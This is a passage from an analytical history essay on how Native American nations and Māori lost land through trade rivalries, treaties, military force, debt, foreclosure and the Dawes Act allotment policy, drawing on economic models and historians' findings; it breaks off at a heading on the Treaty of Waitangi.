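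General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, regarded the presents as bribes. The war had nearly doubled Britain's debt, and he no longer had to outbid France. In 1761 he cut the gifts sharply and restricted the supply of gunpowder, which families needed for hunting. In May 1763 the Ottawa leader Pontiac besieged Detroit, and within two months Native forces had captured eight British posts.

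Amherst was willing to use violence. He proposed spreading smallpox among the Indians, and people at Fort Pitt had already given Delaware visitors blankets from a smallpox hospital. But the British could not win easily, and Pontiac could not take Detroit. He had hoped for French help, and he lifted the siege that October after a French commander told him that France had made peace. Britain recalled Amherst and resumed giving presents, much as France had done.

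The Royal Proclamation of October 1763 had already barred colonists from settling west of the Appalachian Mountains and from buying Native land privately. Only the Crown could buy the land, at a public meeting with the people who held it. This rule, known as pre-emption, protected Native nations from some fraudulent buyers but kept them from seeking a better offer. The ban on settlement was expensive to enforce, and thousands of colonists ignored it.

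### Rivals and farmers

When the American Revolution ended in 1783, Britain gave the United States its claim to the land south of the Great Lakes without consulting the people who lived there. But Britain kept Detroit and other forts, and supplied an alliance of Native nations that was trying to hold the Ohio River as a boundary. In 1791 the alliance killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. Three years later an American army defeated the alliance at Fallen Timbers, and the British garrison nearby refused to let the retreating warriors into its fort. In the Treaty of Greenville (1795), the allied nations ceded most of what is now Ohio for $20,000 in goods, plus $9,500 in goods each year.

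Many of Britain's Native allies fought beside it again in the War of 1812. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh died in the fighting in 1813, and in the peace talks the next year Britain dropped its demand for a separate Native territory. It kept giving its old allies presents but would no longer fight for them.

| Place and period | Rival empire to turn to | Many new farmers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
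| Great Lakes, 1701–60 | Britain | No | Native nations kept the land, and France gave presents and subsidised trade |
| Great Lakes, 1760–75 | None | No | They kept the land, and Britain cut the presents, then restored them after a war |
| Acadia, before 1755 | France or Britain | Yes, on drained marsh | The Mi'kmaq kept the uplands |
| Ohio, 1783–1812 | Britain | Yes | Native nations won battles but lost most of the land |

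When the Great Lakes peoples lost France, they also lost presents, gunpowder and bargaining power. They did not immediately lose their land, because the British around the lakes still mainly wanted furs and peace. Farmers were a greater danger to their land. Ohio had about 45,000 American settlers in 1800 and more than 230,000 in 1810, and British guns had only slowed their advance. French farmers were not always such a threat. The cover of Spence (2019), in *Native Ground, Middle Ground, Battle Ground*, shows the clan symbols Potawatomis used to affirm a transfer of land in Michigan to a Frenchman, François Navarre, in 1785. There was room around existing villages for a few neighbours like him, but not for tens of thousands.

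The government changed along with the settlers between these periods, so their effects are hard to separate. In 1763 London paid for the army in North America and made the rules about land, so it had good reason to restrain its colonists. In 1755 it had paid for a removal that officials in America had chosen. Candela and Geloso note that Canada, where Britain kept control of Indian policy until 1867, had fewer and less intense conflicts than the United States in that period. This fits awkwardly with their praise of statelessness in Acadia, but in both places the people who would have paid for a war had some power to prevent it. In the United States, by contrast, western settlers helped elect the government that sent the army, while taxpayers across the country shared the cost.

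## United States treaties, wars and removal

The United States adopted Britain's rule that only a central government could buy Native land, and it bought by treaty, as it would from a foreign country. It ratified about 368 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. At first it had good reason to buy rather than fight, because it had heavy debts, a tiny army and British garrisons on its border. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that a war started by a few intruders on Indian land could cost other taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He thought it "more just and less expensive" to send soldiers against the intruders.

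The army sometimes evicted squatters. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar removed settlers from treaty land while more kept coming. Squatters also gained political influence as their numbers grew. In 1830 and 1841 Congress gave them the first right to buy public land they had occupied, which made settling on land before the government sold it a reasonable risk.

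### One lawful buyer

A law of 1790 made any purchase of Indian land invalid unless it was made by public treaty under federal authority. The Supreme Court explained the rule in Johnson v. M'Intosh (1823). Land companies had bought tracts in the Illinois country from Native nations in 1773 and 1775, and William McIntosh had later bought land there from the federal government. The Court ruled for McIntosh, and Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Native nations were the rightful occupants of their land and could go on using it, but that European discovery had ended their power to sell it to anyone they pleased.

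Kades points out that discovery was originally a rule for settling claims among Europeans and did not by itself decide what they owed the people already there. He also thinks the two sides probably staged the lawsuit to get a ruling. Justice Joseph Story joined Marshall's unanimous opinion, but in a speech five years later he argued that it violated natural law.

Kades argues that the rule mainly kept prices low by stopping settlers from bidding against each other. Suppose again that land is worth 100 to settlers and 40 to its holders. Several buyers would push the price up towards 100, while a single buyer could hold out for just above 40 without threatening anyone.

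Native nations had their own reasons to limit private land sales. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, argue that such sales left it unclear whose laws applied. If settlers bought farms inside Cherokee country and refused to obey Cherokee law, each sale would weaken the Cherokee government. In 1764, chiefs from 24 nations had agreed with Britain to sell land only from nation to nation. But a nation could have protected its authority by refusing private buyers itself. Marshall's rule took that choice away and also prevented nations from selling to another government that might pay more.

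### Treaties, battles and the army

Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles by decade to test their raid-or-trade model. Treaties far outnumbered battles until 1840. According to Reason's summary of the counts, battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Anderson and McChesney trace the change to the standing army created during the Mexican War of 1846–48, which let settlers who had relied on local militias pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers. According to a passage quoted by Consortium News, the army also created "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare".

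Other figures also suggest that most of the fighting came late. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, writes that the army had fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes with Indians by the end of the nineteenth century. Access Genealogy gives 1,065 actions between regular troops and Indians from 1866 to 1891. If the two counts used similar definitions, the army fought about six times a year before 1866 and more than 40 times a year from 1866 to 1891.

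But the 1840s are a poor date for the change. Conflict with Indians was a main reason for creating the regular army in 1789, according to the National Park Service's *Soldier and Brave*, and taxpayers funded the army's wars from the start. The army had about 12,000 soldiers in 1840, during a long war against the Seminoles in Florida, and about 11,000 in 1850. The army's list of *Named Campaigns* against Indians has none between August 1842 and December 1855, and nine of its 14 headings cover wars that began in 1867 or later. The list leaves out a lot of fighting, but it shows no sign of a turning point in the 1840s.

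The end of the Civil War fits better, because the army seldom had fewer than 25,000 soldiers afterward. But the demand for land had also changed by then. The United States had acquired Texas, Oregon and California in the 1840s, and miners and settlers were crossing the Plains to reach them. In 1862 Congress promised a railway company land along a route that Native nations still partly owned, and pledged to end their title "as rapidly as may be". Each of these changes could have led to more battles even if the army had not grown.

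Militias could also be very violent. The economist Thomas DiLorenzo uses Anderson and McChesney's work to argue that the West was fairly peaceful until the federal army arrived, a view that History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) rejects. California is a strong counterexample. The historian Benjamin Madley found that its state militia expeditions killed more than 1,300 Indians in the 1850s and early 1860s. Congress later repaid the state for much of the expense, which supports the idea that people fight more readily when others pay, but the killings make it doubtful that they need a standing army to do it.

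The counts have a further problem because a treaty could result from a war. In 1814 Andrew Jackson's army defeated a large faction of the Creeks, and the Creek nation then ceded about 23 million acres in one treaty. The lack of treaties after 1871 partly reflects a change in law. The House of Representatives objected to paying for agreements that only the Senate could approve, so Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations. The government kept acquiring land through statutes and presidential orders.

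Some treaties never took effect. In 1851 more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties, ceding about 66.5 million acres and keeping 8.5 million. California's politicians wanted the land the nations had kept, some of which contained gold. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the signers lost their land without payment. One of California's senators argued that the whole army could not have kept miners off the reservations.

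### What force did to the price

*U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, a 2012 article by political scientist Arthur Spirling, compares the wording of almost 600 agreements to measure how harsh their terms were. The terms grew harsher over the nineteenth century, and the end of treaty-making in 1871 made little difference. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling connects the change to the balance of power in the 1820s, well before the Mexican War. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln dates the shift in numbers to the years after 1812, when Indians under pressure from settlers usually had little choice but to sell.

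Wood's 1992 thesis examined land prices rather than wording. The elasticity in its title is the percentage change in the price of land when military force changes by 1 per cent. With an invented elasticity of −0.5, for example, an army 10 per cent stronger would get the same land for about 5 per cent less. Wood concluded that force lowered prices, but this is hard to confirm because soldiers often arrived with settlers who drove away game, which could also have lowered prices by making the land less useful to its holders. The finding does not come from a critic of the raid-or-trade model, since Terry Anderson chaired Wood's thesis committee.

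The model of Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also gives a formula for how much coercion lowers the price of land. Suppose land is worth B to its holders, who value each dollar of the settlers' money at γ dollars. This value is close to 1 if the holders depend on goods that settlers sell, and 0 if they have no use for the money. Without threats, they would accept no less than B/γ.

Let λ ≥ 1 be the settlers' level of violence before the offer. In the model, the holders' chance of keeping their land in a war is 1/λ, so the prospect of keeping it is worth B/λ to them. The lowest price they will accept falls to B/(γλ). If B is 40 and γ is 0.5, that price is 80 without coercion and 20 when λ is 4. Violence also costs the settlers money, and more when people resist. If each unit of λ costs 5, the settlers' best choice is λ = 4, with 20 spent on violence and 20 on the land, instead of 80 on the land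 alone.

The settlers must also choose between buying the land and going to war. War carries a 1/λ chance of losing land worth V, an expected loss of V/λ, while buying costs B/(γλ). More violence reduces both amounts in the same proportion, so it lowers the price but doesn't affect whether the settlers buy or fight. In this example, they buy whenever the land is worth at least 80 to them, however violent they have been. A long run of treaties with few battles could therefore involve a great deal of coercion. This exact proportionality depends on the formula that Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo chose for the odds of winning a war, and real violence could provoke a war that neither side had planned.

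The total price was low. The Independent Institute reports that the United States had paid some $800 million for Indian land by the twentieth century. That is about 42 cents an acre over the 1.9 billion acres of the 48 contiguous states. From 1820, the government's minimum price to settlers was $1.25 an acre. The comparison is rough, because much of the land was desert or mountain and the government later gave some of it away.

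Settlers could also put pressure on neighbouring Native nations without an organised campaign. Carlos and colleagues found that Native nations lost land sooner where more settlers lived in adjacent counties. Some settlers may have moved there because they expected a treaty, but the practice of rewarding squatters gave them a reason to move before a treaty was made and press for one.

### The Cherokee

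By the 1820s the Cherokee had done much of what American officials had urged Indians to do. About 16,500 of them lived in Georgia and the neighbouring states in 1835, mostly as farmers, and the wealthiest ran plantations with enslaved workers. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith, had created a writing system by 1821. The nation had its own courts, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper the next year. Its government refused to sell any more land.

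Georgia had been expecting the Cherokee land within its borders since 1802, when it gave up its claims further west and the federal government promised to buy out the Indians in the state. In December 1828 Georgia passed a law that extended its authority over Cherokee country and barred Indians from testifying against white people in court, so a Cherokee farmer could do little if a white man took his livestock or his house. In 1830 the Indian Removal Act passed the House by 102 to 97. It let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for Indian land in the East, but it did not authorise him to force anyone to leave.

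The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court called them a "domestic dependent nation" and declined to hear the case. The next year, in Worcester v. Georgia, the Court ruled for Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. It held that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Jackson, now president, did nothing to protect the Cherokee from Georgia, and the state began giving away their land by lottery that year.

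In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed the Treaty of New Echota, which exchanged all Cherokee land in the East for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. More than 15,000 people signed a petition against it, but the Senate approved it by one vote more than the required two-thirds. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers rounded up the Cherokee and held them in camps before the journey west. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 people died in the camps and on the way, though no complete count exists.

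Gold cannot have started Georgia's pressure on the Cherokee, because the state passed its law before the gold rush of 1829. The rush did bring in thousands of miners and made the state less willing to wait. Cotton explains southern support for removal in general better than it explains Georgia's pressure, because the best cotton land belonged to the Creeks, Choctaws and Chickasaws in Alabama and Mississippi, while much of Cherokee country was hilly. Georgia's voters still wanted farms in Cherokee country, and the promise of 1802 gave their politicians a grievance against the federal government. Jackson needed southern support, especially in the winter of 1832–33, when South Carolina was defying federal tariffs and he did not want Georgia to join it.

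Racial ideology helps explain why becoming farmers with courts and a newspaper did not protect the Cherokee. Georgia would not accept them as citizens with equal rights, and their cleared fields and houses only made their land more attractive. But prejudice was common elsewhere too. In Michigan, where there was less demand for land, only 651 of about 8,000 Indians moved west. Many of the others lived on reservations or bought land with money from earlier treaties. About 1,000 Cherokee also stayed in the mountains of North Carolina. It seems likely that racism made removal acceptable to many voters, and that the government insisted on it where people wanted the land.

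The Seminoles resisted removal by force rather than through the courts. Their war of 1835–42 killed about 1,500 American soldiers, and historians usually put its cost at $30 million to $40 million. The government removed most of the Seminoles but left a few hundred in the Florida swamps. It spent several times what it had promised the Cherokee, for land that few farmers wanted. The war is hard to explain by the value of the land alone, but other motives could make it rational for some Americans. Slaveholders wanted to recapture people who had escaped to the Seminoles, and officials feared that a Seminole success would encourage other nations to resist.

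### The Lakota and the Black Hills

The Lakota, or western Sioux, were a much stronger military power. In *The Winning of the West*, White (1978) traces their expansion across the Plains in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and disputes an older view that Plains warfare was little more than a dangerous game. By the 1860s they had pushed the Crow out of much of the Powder River country, in what is now Wyoming and Montana.

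In 1866 the army built forts there to protect a road to the Montana goldfields. The Lakota leader Red Cloud and his Cheyenne and Arapaho allies attacked the forts' supply trains and woodcutters. That December they killed Captain William Fetterman and all 80 of his men. The army was also occupying the defeated South and guarding the new transcontinental railway, which would soon provide another way to reach Montana. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868) the government agreed to abandon the forts.

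The treaty, which followed an American defeat, also set aside the western half of present-day South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux. The government promised, in unusually clear terms, not to take any of this reservation by a later treaty unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed.

Six years later an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Black Hills. The United States was in a depression, and miners rushed in. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills, and the Lakota refused. President Ulysses Grant then quietly stopped using the army to keep miners out, and his officials ordered Lakota living away from the agencies to report there or face attack. In June 1876 Lakota and Cheyenne warriors killed Custer and more than 200 of his men at the Little Bighorn.

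Congress responded by cutting off the Lakotas' food rations until they gave up the hills. Hunters were destroying the bison herds that had fed the peoples of the Plains for 10,000 years, according to the Montana Historical Society, so the threat was serious. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement, but Congress made it law in February 1877.

Red Cloud won because the government was defending a road it could replace, but his victory did not bind the government to its promise once the land became valuable. This is Fearon's commitment problem. If the Lakota had known in 1868 that they would lose the Black Hills within ten years, they might have kept fighting while the army was busy elsewhere. The rule about signatures did not help either, because only the government that had made the promise could enforce it.

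The Sioux spent decades trying to sue over the Black Hills. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States had taken the land without fair payment. It upheld an award of about $105 million, made up of the land's 1877 value of $17.1 million plus 5 per cent simple interest for each year since. The Sioux nations refused the money because they wanted the land back and feared that accepting payment would end their claim. The unclaimed money has since grown to more than $1 billion.

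In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's terms, γ is 0 for this sale, and no amount of money is enough. The Sioux have kept refusing for more than forty years, although some of their reservations are among the poorest places in the country, which suggests that they aren't bargaining for a higher price.

### How much land Native nations lost

The sociologist Justin Farrell and colleagues measured the total loss in a 2021 article in *Science*. They assembled treaties, court records, maps and tribal archives for nearly 400 Native nations in what are now the 48 contiguous states, and compared each nation's historical territory with its present land. The combined area had fallen by 98.9 per cent when they counted shared territory once for every nation that used it, and by 93.9 per cent when they counted each piece of land only once.

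Farrell and colleagues found that about 42 per cent of the nations in their data have no land today that the federal government or a state recognises as theirs. Those that do have land hold, on average, 2.6 per cent of their former area. Nations had moved an average of 239 kilometres, and their present lands are more exposed to extreme heat and less likely to lie over valuable oil and gas than their former lands.

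These percentages depend on uncertain historical boundaries. Peoples moved, shared hunting grounds and took land from each other, as the Lakota did from the Crow, so the result depends partly on when the records begin. Many of the records also come from the governments that acquired the land, and small nations that disappeared early appear in few of them. These errors could shift the percentages somewhat but could hardly turn a near-total loss into a moderate one. The data are much less useful for distinguishing trade from force, because a freely negotiated sale, a treaty signed under threat of starvation and a conquest all reduce a nation's land in the same way.

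## Debt, mortgages and allotment in the United States

Native people also lost land through loans, taxes and inheritance, usually in ways that were valid under colonial or American law. Carlos and colleagues describe a range from free exchange to outright theft. Mortgages and tax sales are hard to place on that range because the borrower or owner had often signed a document, but settlers and their governments had written the rules for what happened next.

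### Land as security in New England

In England, a creditor could seize a debtor's cattle or furniture much more easily than his land. The legal scholar K-Sue Park explains in the Pushkin podcast *Land, Not Liberty* that an unpaid lender might move into the debtor's house for a while but could not take the land permanently. Foreclosure lets a lender keep the land pledged for an unpaid loan. In *Money, Mortgages, and the Conquest of America* (2016), Park argues that colonists first practised easy foreclosure on land they acquired from Indigenous people. Colonies later applied similar rules to settlers, and in 1732 Parliament made land liable for debts throughout Britain's American colonies.

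English courts were already ordering foreclosure on some mortgages in the seventeenth century, so colonists did not invent it. But these courts usually gave a late borrower more time to pay and recover the land, and they did not let creditors sell a family's land over an ordinary shop debt.

New England fur traders such as John Pynchon of Springfield, Massachusetts, supplied Native customers with cloth and other goods on credit and accepted land as security. As beaver became scarce, the customers had less to repay them with. Suppose a trader lends goods that cost him 10, to be repaid with furs worth 15 or, if the borrower defaults, land worth 50. With these invented numbers, he makes 5 on the furs or 40 on the land. He therefore has a reason to lend to people who cannot repay, whereas an Angolan caravan that gave credit had a reason to keep villagers alive and working.

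The largest of these mortgages arose from a fine that the United Colonies, a league of New England governments, imposed on the Narragansett in 1660 for damage in Connecticut. *Letter by John Winthrop discharging Narragansett debt* puts the payment at 595 fathoms of wampum, the strings of shell beads that served as money. The Atherton Company, a group of land speculators, paid the fine and took a mortgage on the Narragansett country. When the Narragansett failed to repay the company within a few months, it claimed about 400 square miles. Winthrop was governor of Connecticut, a commissioner of the league and a partner in the company, so he stood to gain if the Narragansett could not repay the debt.

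The company had already acquired two tracts from a Narragansett leader, Coginaquand, in 1659. *The Narragansett Planters* (Miller, 1933) quotes a deed that presents the land as a gift made out of "greate love" for Englishmen, although the company paid 300 fathoms of wampum. Rhode Island had banned unapproved purchases of Native land the year before, but the ban did not cover gifts.

Foreclosure did not give the company secure possession. Rhode Island disputed its claim, and royal commissioners ruled against it in 1665. Another royal commission upheld the claim in 1683, after the colonists had crushed the Narragansett in King Philip's War.

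### Jefferson's plan for debt

The United States began opening government trading houses for Native customers in the 1790s. In *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison, Governor of the Indiana Territory*, a private letter of February 1803, Jefferson explained how these stores could help the government acquire land. They would sell at cost, which private traders could not afford to do. The government would "be glad to see the good and influential individuals among them run in debt", because people who owed more than they could pay became willing to give up land.

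Jefferson also wrote that game was declining and that Indians who took up farming would no longer need large forests. He may have believed the exchange would benefit both sides. But he added that the Indians must see "we have only to shut our hand to crush them", and that the government should seize the whole country of any tribe that went to war. A debtor thinking of refusing to sell had to consider that threat.

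The plan depended on nations giving up shared land to pay individuals' debts. Suppose a chief owes 1,000, and his nation of 100 families can clear the debt by giving up land that is worth 5,000 to them. If the families share the loss equally, each loses 50, but the chief's family also gains 1,000 because its debt is cleared. Settlers had a similar incentive to start a war when taxpayers elsewhere would pay for it.

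### The Choctaw cession of 1805

The best-documented debts of this kind were owed to Panton, Leslie and Company, a private firm run by Scottish merchants in Spanish Florida. It sold goods on credit to the Choctaw and their neighbours in return for deerskins. According to American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805*, the firm claimed that the Choctaw owed it $46,000 and asked the United States to let them pay in land. The government refused to let a private company acquire the land but was willing to buy it, with money that was nominally for the Choctaw but would go to the traders.

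Jefferson wanted land along the Mississippi River. He later told the Senate that the Choctaw, under pressure from their creditors, had first offered land elsewhere, which the government rejected as unsuitable. On 16 November 1805 they ceded about 4.1 million acres in what is now southern Mississippi and Alabama. Oklahoma State University's *Treaty with the Choctaw, 1805* sets aside $48,000 for Choctaw debts and for damage to settlers' livestock and other property, without dividing the sum between the two. Choctaw Nation's *1805 Treaty of Limits* (2022) shows that another $2,500 went to the interpreter John Pitchlynn.

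| Recipient | Payment |
|---|---|
| Merchants, and settlers with damaged property | $48,000 |
| John Pitchlynn | $2,500 |
| Three leading chiefs | $500 each, plus $150 a year each while in office |
| The Choctaw nation | Goods worth $3,000 a year |

More than nine-tenths of the immediate cash therefore went to creditors and settlers. At 6 per cent interest, $50,000 would have funded the annual goods forever. Adding that to the immediate payments gives a price of about two and a half cents an acre, when the government's minimum price to settlers was $2 an acre. The government's profit was smaller than the difference between these prices because it had to survey the land and wait years for buyers, and much of the land was poor pine country.

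The Choctaw had some bargaining power. They did not sell the land on the Mississippi that Jefferson wanted most, and he was disappointed enough to keep the treaty from the Senate until 1808. They could delay a sale or influence which land they sold, but they could not invite another government to pay their debts in return for less land.

The Chickasaw had made a similar treaty that July. govinfo's *Treaty with the Chickasaws, 1805* provides $20,000 for the nation and to pay its debts to merchants. TNGenWeb's *Treaty with the Chickasaw, 1805* records that two leaders, George Colbert and O'Koy, received $1,000 each, officially for services to their nation and at the request of its council. The payments may have been an honest reward, a bribe to support the sale, or both.

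In Spanish Florida, where the American ban on private purchases did not apply, Panton, Leslie and Company took land directly from its debtors. In 1804 Creek and Seminole leaders gave it more than a million acres to cancel debts of about $66,000. That was probably more per acre than the Choctaw received, but still only a few cents. Being allowed to sell to private buyers did little for the Creek and Seminole, because they owed money to the only firm likely to buy.

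### Dividing the reservations

By the 1880s most Native land was in reservations that each nation held in common. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into individual plots without its people's consent. This policy, called allotment, gave each head of a family 160 acres, each single adult or orphan 80, and each other child 40. The amounts doubled where the land was fit only for grazing. People had four years to choose a plot, after which an official could choose for them.

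On a hypothetical reservation of a million acres with 2,000 people, the 500 heads of family would receive 80,000 acres, the 200 single adults 16,000 and the 900 children 36,000. The 400 wives would receive nothing in their own names. These plots total 132,000 acres, so 87 per cent of the reservation would become "surplus". In 1891 Congress changed the standard plot to 80 acres for every person, including wives. That would raise the total here to 160,000 acres and still leave 84 per cent as surplus.

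The government could then negotiate to buy the surplus land and sell it to settlers. It kept the proceeds in the Treasury, and Congress decided how to spend them on the tribe's behalf.

The nation was supposed to consent to this sale, but the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache of Oklahoma found that Congress could proceed without their consent. Their treaty of 1867 required three-quarters of the adult men to approve any cession of land. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf argued that an agreement of 1892 had too few valid signatures and that interpreters had misled those who signed. Congress approved a revised version anyway, and in 1901 the government opened about two million acres to settlers, paying the three nations about a dollar an acre. The Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could override the treaty.

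Owners of individual plots had more protection at first. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, and during that time the owner could not sell or mortgage it and the state could not tax it. Supporters of the Act expected owners to become self-sufficient farmers in those years. When the trust ended, the owner received full title.

### Early title, taxes and sales

Congress weakened this protection well before the first trust periods ended. From 1902, heirs could sell inherited land with official approval. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior end the trust early for any owner he judged "competent and capable" of managing his or her affairs.

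Such an owner received a document called a fee patent, and the plot became taxable at once. An owner with little cash might miss the tax payments, and the county could then sell the plot. Owners could mortgage the land to pay the tax or buy equipment, but one bad harvest might then lead to foreclosure. Others sold the land themselves, often cheaply, to buyers who knew the owners needed money. The Burke Act barred creditors from seizing the land for debts that predated the patent, but an owner could still mortgage it to pay those debts.

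Some people applied for patents, which gave them full title to their land, but others received them without asking. In 1917 the commissioner of Indian affairs, Cato Sells, announced that most adults with less than half Indian ancestry would get full title, so officials now treated ancestry as evidence of competence. They issued more than 17,000 patents in about four years, exceeding the total for the previous decade. Investigators repeatedly found that most recipients soon lost their land.

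Native nations and individuals held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. By the usual estimate, about 60 million of the 90 million acres lost were surplus land that the government bought or opened to settlers. Individuals or their heirs sold or lost another 27 million, about two-thirds of all the land that individuals had received. The remaining few million reflect rounding and gaps in the records.

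The Burke Act explains less of the loss than people often assume, because about two-thirds of the lost land never belonged to an individual Native owner who could have decided whether to sell it.

### Why the shares became so small

The problem with land that stayed in trust was divided ownership. When an owner died, the heirs usually inherited shares in the whole plot rather than separate pieces of it. If a 160-acre plot passes to four heirs, and every heir in turn leaves four more, the plot has 256 owners after four generations, each with a share equivalent to about 0.6 acres. Allottees could not leave their trust land by will until 1910, and many people died without a will even after that.

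The Supreme Court described an extreme case in Hodel v. Irving (1987). A 40-acre plot on the Lake Traverse reservation in the Dakotas had 439 owners. It brought in $1,080 a year in rent, of which the owner of the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. The government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering the plot.

Anyone who wants to build on or farm such a plot needs the agreement of many other owners, some of whom may be impossible to find. Officials commonly leased the land to outsiders and divided the rent. The paperwork for buying out the other owners could cost more than the land was worth. Between 2012 and 2022 the federal government spent about $1.7 billion buying shares equivalent to nearly three million acres from willing sellers and transferring them to tribes, but millions of small shares remain.

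### Effects on farming and income

The economic historian Leonard Carlson found that Native farming had been growing before allotment and declined afterward. This counts against the claim that people would not farm without individual plots. On many reservations, families already had a recognised right to the fields they worked, though they could not sell them to outsiders.

Later studies find that land in trust is less productive than land with full title. In a 1992 article, Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck estimated that farm output per acre was 30 to 40 per cent lower on individual trust plots and 80 to 90 per cent lower on tribal trust land. In a 2020 working paper, Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Bryan Leonard used satellite data to compare plots on the same reservations and found that land was used more intensively where owners had full title.

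Buyers probably took the best plots first, which could make trust status look more harmful to output than it is. Comparing nearby plots reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Even if full title does raise output, the gain goes to the current owners, many of whom are not Native, and not to the families who lost the land.

In another 2020 article, Leonard, Dominic Parker and Anderson examined incomes across whole reservations and found that good farmland had not reliably made reservations richer, which they attributed partly to allotment. The government divided the best farmland most readily, leaving a patchwork of tribal, trust and private plots that is hard to manage. Tribes with poor soil often kept more of their land together.

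### How much choice owners had

Defenders of allotment argue that it gave people their own property, which some then chose to sell. Some Native people did want individual titles. After the government forced the Ponca out of Nebraska in 1877, a group of their Omaha neighbours petitioned for titles, hoping to avoid being removed too. Some later owners sold part of their land to build a house or buy livestock, and the government would have treated them as children by permanently forbidding such sales.

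Those owners did choose, but the defence does not apply to the surplus land or to patents that nobody had requested. Federal courts held in the 1920s that officials could not end an owner's tax exemption without consent. In 1927 Congress let the secretary of the interior cancel patents that owners had not wanted, but only if they had not sold or mortgaged the land, which excluded those who had lost most.

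Critics said from the start that Congress had designed the allotment policy to transfer land. In 1880 a minority of the House committee on Indian affairs wrote that the real aim of an early version was "to get at the Indian lands". Senator Henry Teller of Colorado predicted the next year that Indians who had lost their titles would "curse the hand that was raised professedly in their defense".

The 25-year trust is evidence against the simplest form of this criticism, because Congress would not have banned sales for a generation if it had wanted people to lose their plots quickly. The Act of 1887 seems to have been a compromise between reformers who wanted Native farmers and westerners who wanted land. Settlers got the surplus almost immediately, and Congress then removed the protections on individual plots one at a time. By 1917 officials could see that patents usually led to the loss of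 the land, so they very probably expected the sales that followed when they issued patents faster.

### Nichols on dispossession that creates property

One philosophical objection to Indigenous land claims is that people cannot say both that nobody can own the earth and that it was stolen from them, because without a concept of property they had nothing to steal. Nichols (2020), in *Theft Is Property!*, replies that colonial governments often created the property and transferred it in the same process, which he calls "recursive dispossession". Theft ordinarily requires an existing owner, but in this process people become the "original owners" of something saleable only as they lose it. They "come to 'have' something they cannot use, except by alienating it to another".

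Before allotment, a Kiowa family could live and graze animals on the reservation but could not mortgage any of it. The government gave the family a plot with a legal boundary and later a title, which meant that a bank would lend against the land and the county could tax it. A family with too little land or money to farm profitably could often get much from the plot only by selling it. In *Property*, Park describes a similar change in the colonies, where owning land had mainly meant having a right to use it but increasingly became a way to raise money.

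Nichols's phrase is too strong for owners who farmed or leased their plots for decades. Property in land also sometimes existed before colonists arrived. Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, reported in 1643 that Native people in New England kept exact boundaries and sold small pieces of ground to each other. These landholders could complain of theft in the ordinary sense, and Nichols accepts that colonisation included plenty of that.

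His argument explains why a valid title and a signed deed are weak evidence of a free sale when the buyer's government has just created the title and set the taxes on it. New Zealand's government began using a court to turn Māori customary land into saleable titles in the 1860s, more than twenty years before the Dawes Act.

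## New Zealand from musket trade to land court

In 1800 Māori owned and governed all of New Zealand. Over the next forty years, whalers, traders and missionaries arrived and bought food, timber and flax fibre for rope with tools, blankets and muskets. Te Papa, the national museum, points out that Britain had no authority there, so these Europeans relied on chiefs for protection. By 1840 about 2,000 of them lived among perhaps 80,000 Māori.

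Some traders married into leading families. *Pre-market economy*, an entry in the national online encyclopedia Te Ara, describes how John Kent married a daughter of the Waikato chief Te Wherowhero in 1828, then shipped the tribe's flax, pork, potatoes and timber overseas. Europeans who treated a chief badly could be killed. The NZ Herald reports that a young chief complained of mistreatment aboard the *Boyd* in 1809, and that local Māori lured the captain ashore and killed him. They then killed most of the others on the ship, which had carried about 70 people.

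### The Musket Wars

In 1820 a musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Keane's *Musket wars*. Tribes paid this price because their enemies were buying muskets too. Some worked so hard to produce goods for the gun trade that they could not grow enough food for themselves, according to Keane's *Te Māori i te ohanga*.

Hongi Hika, a leader of the northern Ngāpuhi, brought hundreds of muskets back from Sydney in 1821. Over the next two years he defeated peoples around Auckland, Thames, Waikato and Rotorua, most of whom had few guns or none. Keane estimates that such wars killed about 20,000 people, directly or indirectly, mostly between 1818 and 1840, though nobody counted the dead. NZHistory, a government history site, puts the whole population at perhaps 100,000.

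In 1835 two tribes sailed on a European ship to the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there, about 1,700 people, had a long-standing rule against killing and decided not to fight. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. The tribes decided to invade without European involvement, but European trade had supplied the guns and the ship.

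These wars had causes besides muskets. The historian Angela Ballara argues that they continued older feuds under Māori rules of revenge. Keane also gives some weight to potatoes, another European import, which women and slaves could grow while the men were away fighting. Early muskets were poor weapons, and in 1807 or 1808 Ngāti Whātua had ambushed and beaten Ngāpuhi without muskets. But muskets let one tribe destroy another far away, until most tribes had them. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* explains that campaigns had become too costly by the 1830s. The first tribes to trade with Europeans therefore gained at the expense of those that traded later, for about fifteen years.

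### Two versions of a treaty

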